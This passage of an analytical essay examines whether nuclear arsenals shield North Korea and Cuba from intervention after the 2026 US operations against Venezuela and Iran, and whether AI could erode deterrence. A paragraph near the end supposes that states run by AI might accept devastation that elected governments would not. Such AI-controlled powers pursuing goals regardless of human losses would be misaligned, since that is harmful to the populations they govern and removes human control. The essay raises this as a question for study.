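North Korea pursued nuclear weapons after it lost the Soviet nuclear umbrella, and they extended the threat to Japan and the United States. According to a North Korean book on the American bombing of Yugoslavia in the 1990s, quoted in *Saving Socialism*, the Yugoslavs lost because they could not hit aircraft at 12,000 metres or ships 300 kilometres away.

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that it had 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for up to 90, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a much higher estimate from another think tank, based on production rates at known and recently expanded plants. SIPRI's estimate is safer because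 stored material is not a finished weapon. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts 12,187 warheads worldwide, of which 60 would be about 0.5 percent.

North Korea's nuclear arsenal is growing. 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) estimates that the country can make material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year. If it turned all of that into warheads, it would have about 120 to 220 by the start of 2035.

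Only a few of North Korea's missiles could reach the United States, but many more can reach South Korea and Japan. US military intelligence judged in 2025 that the country had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and could have 50 by 2035, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026).

North Korea's allies are the third layer, though China saved the regime before the other two existed. In October 1950 American and South Korean troops took Pyongyang and pushed towards the Chinese border, and China sent in an army that drove them back. A 1961 treaty still commits China to help if anyone attacks North Korea, and Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026. Russia made a similar promise in 2024, and the commander of US forces in Korea said in 2025 that Russia was sharing more nuclear and missile technology with North Korea.

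Neither China nor Russia is certain to keep its promise to defend North Korea. A Chinese state newspaper wrote in 2017 that China should stay neutral if North Korea struck first, and Russia has few troops to spare while it fights in Ukraine. But whatever the treaties say, an attacker would have to consider the possibility of war with two large nuclear powers.

### What protected Cuba

Cuba hosted nuclear weapons only briefly, and they belonged to the Soviet Union. Moscow began installing missiles there in 1962, the year after Cuban forces defeated about 1,400 American-trained exiles at the Bay of Pigs. When the United States discovered the missiles in October, its planners expected an invasion to cause about 18,500 American casualties in ten days. John F. Kennedy instead promised not to invade if the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles under UN inspection.

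Fidel Castro refused to admit the inspectors, so the promise never became a formal agreement. Later presidents kept it anyway, and Richard Nixon's government reaffirmed it in 1970. A Soviet brigade of around 3,000 soldiers stayed on the island. It was too small to stop an invasion, but its presence meant that an invasion would kill Soviet troops.

Both protections lapsed around 1991. Cuba's army shrank with its economy, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency concluded in the late 1990s that the country was no longer a significant military threat. This weakness may have protected Cuba better than a larger army would have. An invasion would have brought an occupation and a wave of refugees, and Washington no longer saw a danger to remove. But weakness protects Cuba only while American leaders care more about threats than about who governs the country, which began to matter a great deal to them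 in 2026.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 the United States bombed targets in and around Caracas while special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, who were then arraigned in New York. The raid followed four months of strikes on alleged drug boats, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Confrontation With Venezuela*.

The United States left Maduro's government in place, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as interim president. President Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition and that Rodríguez seemed willing to do what Washington thought necessary. He warned that she could "pay a very big price" if she didn't, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026). The EU asylum agency's *Aftermath of US intervention* (2026) reports that the structure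 of Maduro's authoritarian government was still in place months later.

The attack on Iran was far larger. On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran's leaders, nuclear sites, missile bases and air defences. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and scores of senior officials, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Background on Iran and Operation Epic Fury*. Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged Iranians to use the chance to overthrow the Islamic Republic (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. and Israeli Military Operations Against Iran*, 2026).

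Iranians did not overthrow the regime. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within weeks. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) declared after 38 days that American forces had met their objectives and that Iran had agreed to a ceasefire. The two sides have since exchanged strikes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) judged that in September the regime did not appear at risk of imminent collapse. Levitsky and Way class Iran as a revolutionary regime, and its survival fits their view that such regimes hold together under attack.

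According to press reports, AI played a supporting role in both operations. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2026 that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude model in the Venezuelan raid, but did not say what they used it for. The paper also reported that the US command for the Middle East used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. No public evidence shows that either attack would have failed without it.

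Both regimes survived, but their rulers were removed within two months of each other, so a regime's durability does little to protect the person at its head. The Venezuelan operation also suggests that a stronger power could avoid having to occupy a country by seizing the ruler and dictating terms to the deputy. A regime could last for decades under such an arrangement with little freedom to refuse the stronger power's demands, including that it accept foreign AI. But the arrangement depends on an obedient deputy, and Mojtaba Khamenei has been much less accommodating than Rodríguez.

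### How Pyongyang and Havana responded

North Korea responded by publicising its plans to retaliate if an enemy killed Kim. Its revised constitution, which South Korea released in May, gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate their use to a nuclear command organisation. The historian Andrei Lankov called Iran "the wake-up call" in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*.

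North Korea's policy of automatic nuclear retaliation is at least four years old, though much of the press treated it as new. Under a September 2022 law, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered Kim's command, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) concludes that the constitution most likely formalizes existing war plans. The attacks on Venezuela and Iran may explain why Kim wanted to publicize those plans.

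Cuba said that 32 of its soldiers and security officers died in the raid on Maduro in Venezuela. In January, its National Defence Council reviewed plans for moving the country to a state of war. Its leaders have since offered to talk but refused to discuss political change.

Many Cuban exiles expected Cuba to be next. One reason it was not, according to Vasquez's summary of The Atlantic's investigation, is that the war with Iran drew aircraft carriers and warplanes to the Middle East, leaving few for a similar operation in Cuba. Washington also had the fuel blockade as a cheaper way to apply pressure. If that explanation is right, Cuba has been safe this year partly because of the war with Iran, and it could lose that protection if the ships return.

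Unlike North Korea, Venezuela, Iran and Cuba have no nuclear weapons. Three cases in one year are weak evidence that such weapons deter intervention, especially since North Korea also borders China and can strike Seoul. But Kim will probably conclude that his nuclear weapons protect him.

### Whether AI could disarm North Korea

An attacker could try to defeat a nuclear arsenal by destroying the weapons before launch, shooting down the missiles afterwards, or preventing the order to fire. Experts disagree about how much AI would help.

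Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such attacks have been out of reach mainly because of their cost. For example, if a new missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and a dense network of radar satellites to follow mobile launchers in any weather. More accurate missiles could destroy their targets with small warheads that cause little fallout, which would weaken the moral objection to a first strike.

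Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. Research and administration make up about half to two thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and automated production, which he thinks likely but cannot show.

Against North Korea, however, the attacker does not need a favourable ratio. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most of them would be over other parts of the world at launch. Ten missiles fired together from one area would take about 16,000 interceptors. These would cost $160 billion at $10 million each, or $16 billion at a tenth of that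 price, which the United States could easily afford.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the sceptics' case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A country can hide its launchers in tunnels and under bridges, move them at night or under cloud, and mix them with decoys. An attacker has to find all of them at once and cannot rehearse. Many of the countermeasures are cheap, and even a regime that refused AI could use ones such as hanging netting over its roads.

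They also doubt that missile defence would work, since decoys cost less than interceptors and an attacker can switch to drones, torpedoes or smuggled bombs. They mention a proposed American system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It is harder to judge whether an attack could disrupt a state's command system. AI-assisted hacking might delay an order to fire, but some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and several states have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders die.

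Much of this reassurance applies better to Russia and China than to North Korea. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider missile submarines the safest weapons, and North Korea has no proven ones. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026) finds that most of the country's nuclear force travels by road. North Korea is small and mountainous, with few roads, so the launchers are easier to follow, according to an analysis by 19FortyFive. Lalwani and Winter-Levy themselves think American defences could probably stop a single missile.

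How much safety a larger arsenal adds depends on how the attacker's methods combine. The table assumes that each missile's fate is independent and shows the chance that none reaches the United States:

| Launchers destroyed | Surviving missiles intercepted | 10 missiles | 50 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 78% | 28% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% | 95% |

Increasing its arsenal from 10 missiles to 50 protects North Korea very well against a fairly good attacker but poorly against an excellent one. Even in the attacker's best case, the United States has a one in 20 chance of losing at least one city, and no president could verify the 99 percent figure beforehand.

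The table also leaves out the threat to Seoul. An attacker who destroyed every North Korean intercontinental missile would still face shorter-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and thousands of artillery guns. South Korea would have to accept that risk, or the United States would have to attack over its objections. AI is therefore more likely to erode North Korea's ability to threaten the United States than its ability to deter an attack.

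Lalwani and Winter-Levy concede that a sudden advance could put the attacker ahead of every countermeasure for a time. Outsiders would not see an improvement in software for analysing satellite images, so North Korea might not know that it needed to hide its launchers differently. A regime without good AI of its own would be especially slow to notice.

### Whether a stronger power would want to act

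States have often passed up the chance to attack a weaker rival. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union before 1949. Zvi notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a review of a proposal for deterring AI projects, that preventive strikes are rare even when they would make strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb.

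Lalwani and Winter-Levy say that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still cannot coerce it. An advantage ten times larger might not be enough either.

Backwardness alone gives nobody a reason to invade. Washington's stated grounds for using force in 2026 were drugs in Venezuela and missiles and nuclear weapons in Iran, and Trump also wanted American companies to rebuild Venezuela's oil industry. A poor country that threatens no one and has little worth taking is fairly safe by that standard. North Korea is poor but threatening. Its weapons protect Kim, but they are also the best motive for attacking him, and each new missile that can reach California gives the United States a stronger reason to look for a way to destroy it.

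If AI raised the value of minerals and energy, foreign powers would have more reason to seize them from some poor countries, but buying Cuban nickel would usually still cost less than going to war for it.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that small nuclear powers will lose their independence without a war. The leading states could outgrow them, and a patron that controls their fuel and food could dictate their policy, as China partly can in North Korea. The essay goes too far in claiming that they must eventually fall. That claim relies heavily on the example of the Soviet Union, which collapsed after its leaders chose to reform. A regime that refuses to reform and keeps a few dozen warheads could survive for a very long time, though poor and dependent.

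A reader of the essay raises a more worrying possibility, that nuclear weapons could deter the leading powers less if those powers were run by AI. Deterrence works because attackers value what they would lose. A state run by AI, with its industry dispersed and copies of its systems stored safely, might accept damage that no elected government would. North Korea's warheads would then protect it less, however many it had.

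### Whether a threatened ruler would delegate

Kim's fear of a surprise attack has already pushed him to prepare to share the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War describes South Korean plans for precision strikes on the North's launchers and leaders. One successful strike on Kim could disable the whole arsenal if only he can order a launch. Giving officers that authority in advance would let them retaliate, but a disloyal or frightened officer could also use it to start a nuclear war or bargain with the enemy.

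An automatic system would appeal to a ruler who distrusts his officers, but it would also be dangerous, as Khang Vu explains in the article that QOSHE reprinted. AI could mistake a broken communication link for an attack on the leadership, or a harmless object for a missile. North Korea could train it on Russian data from the war in Ukraine, but that war is mostly fought on land, so AI for the nuclear forces would have to be trained on simulations. Data centres would also become targets, and strikes on them could start the war that the system was meant to deter.

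As far as outsiders can tell, the constitution delegates retaliation to an organisation of people. Automatic retaliation would not require advanced AI either. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used the sensors and computers of the time to build Perimeter, a system meant to launch a counterattack if it detected that the leadership had been destroyed. A ruler who refused AI everywhere else could install something similar.

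Air defence and drones are a stronger test, because a defender must respond as fast as the enemy attacks. If an attacker sent 2,000 drones at once and each needed a decision within ten seconds, a defender would need 2,000 trained operators at their screens or a machine that could decide without them. North Korea could not wait for Kim's approval, and jamming might cut its operators off from their own drones. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler whom citizens cannot remove may still adopt a technology to avoid invasion, and that pressure would be strongest in air defence and drone warfare.

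Kim has some room to refuse even military AI, because he can answer a superior air force by threatening nuclear escalation. Cuba cannot make that threat. Its government could buy a few automated defences, but these would not stop the United States, so it would gain little security from delegating and could lose control of some of its own weapons. The weakest regimes may therefore have less reason to hand military decisions to AI than regimes strong enough for it to make a difference.
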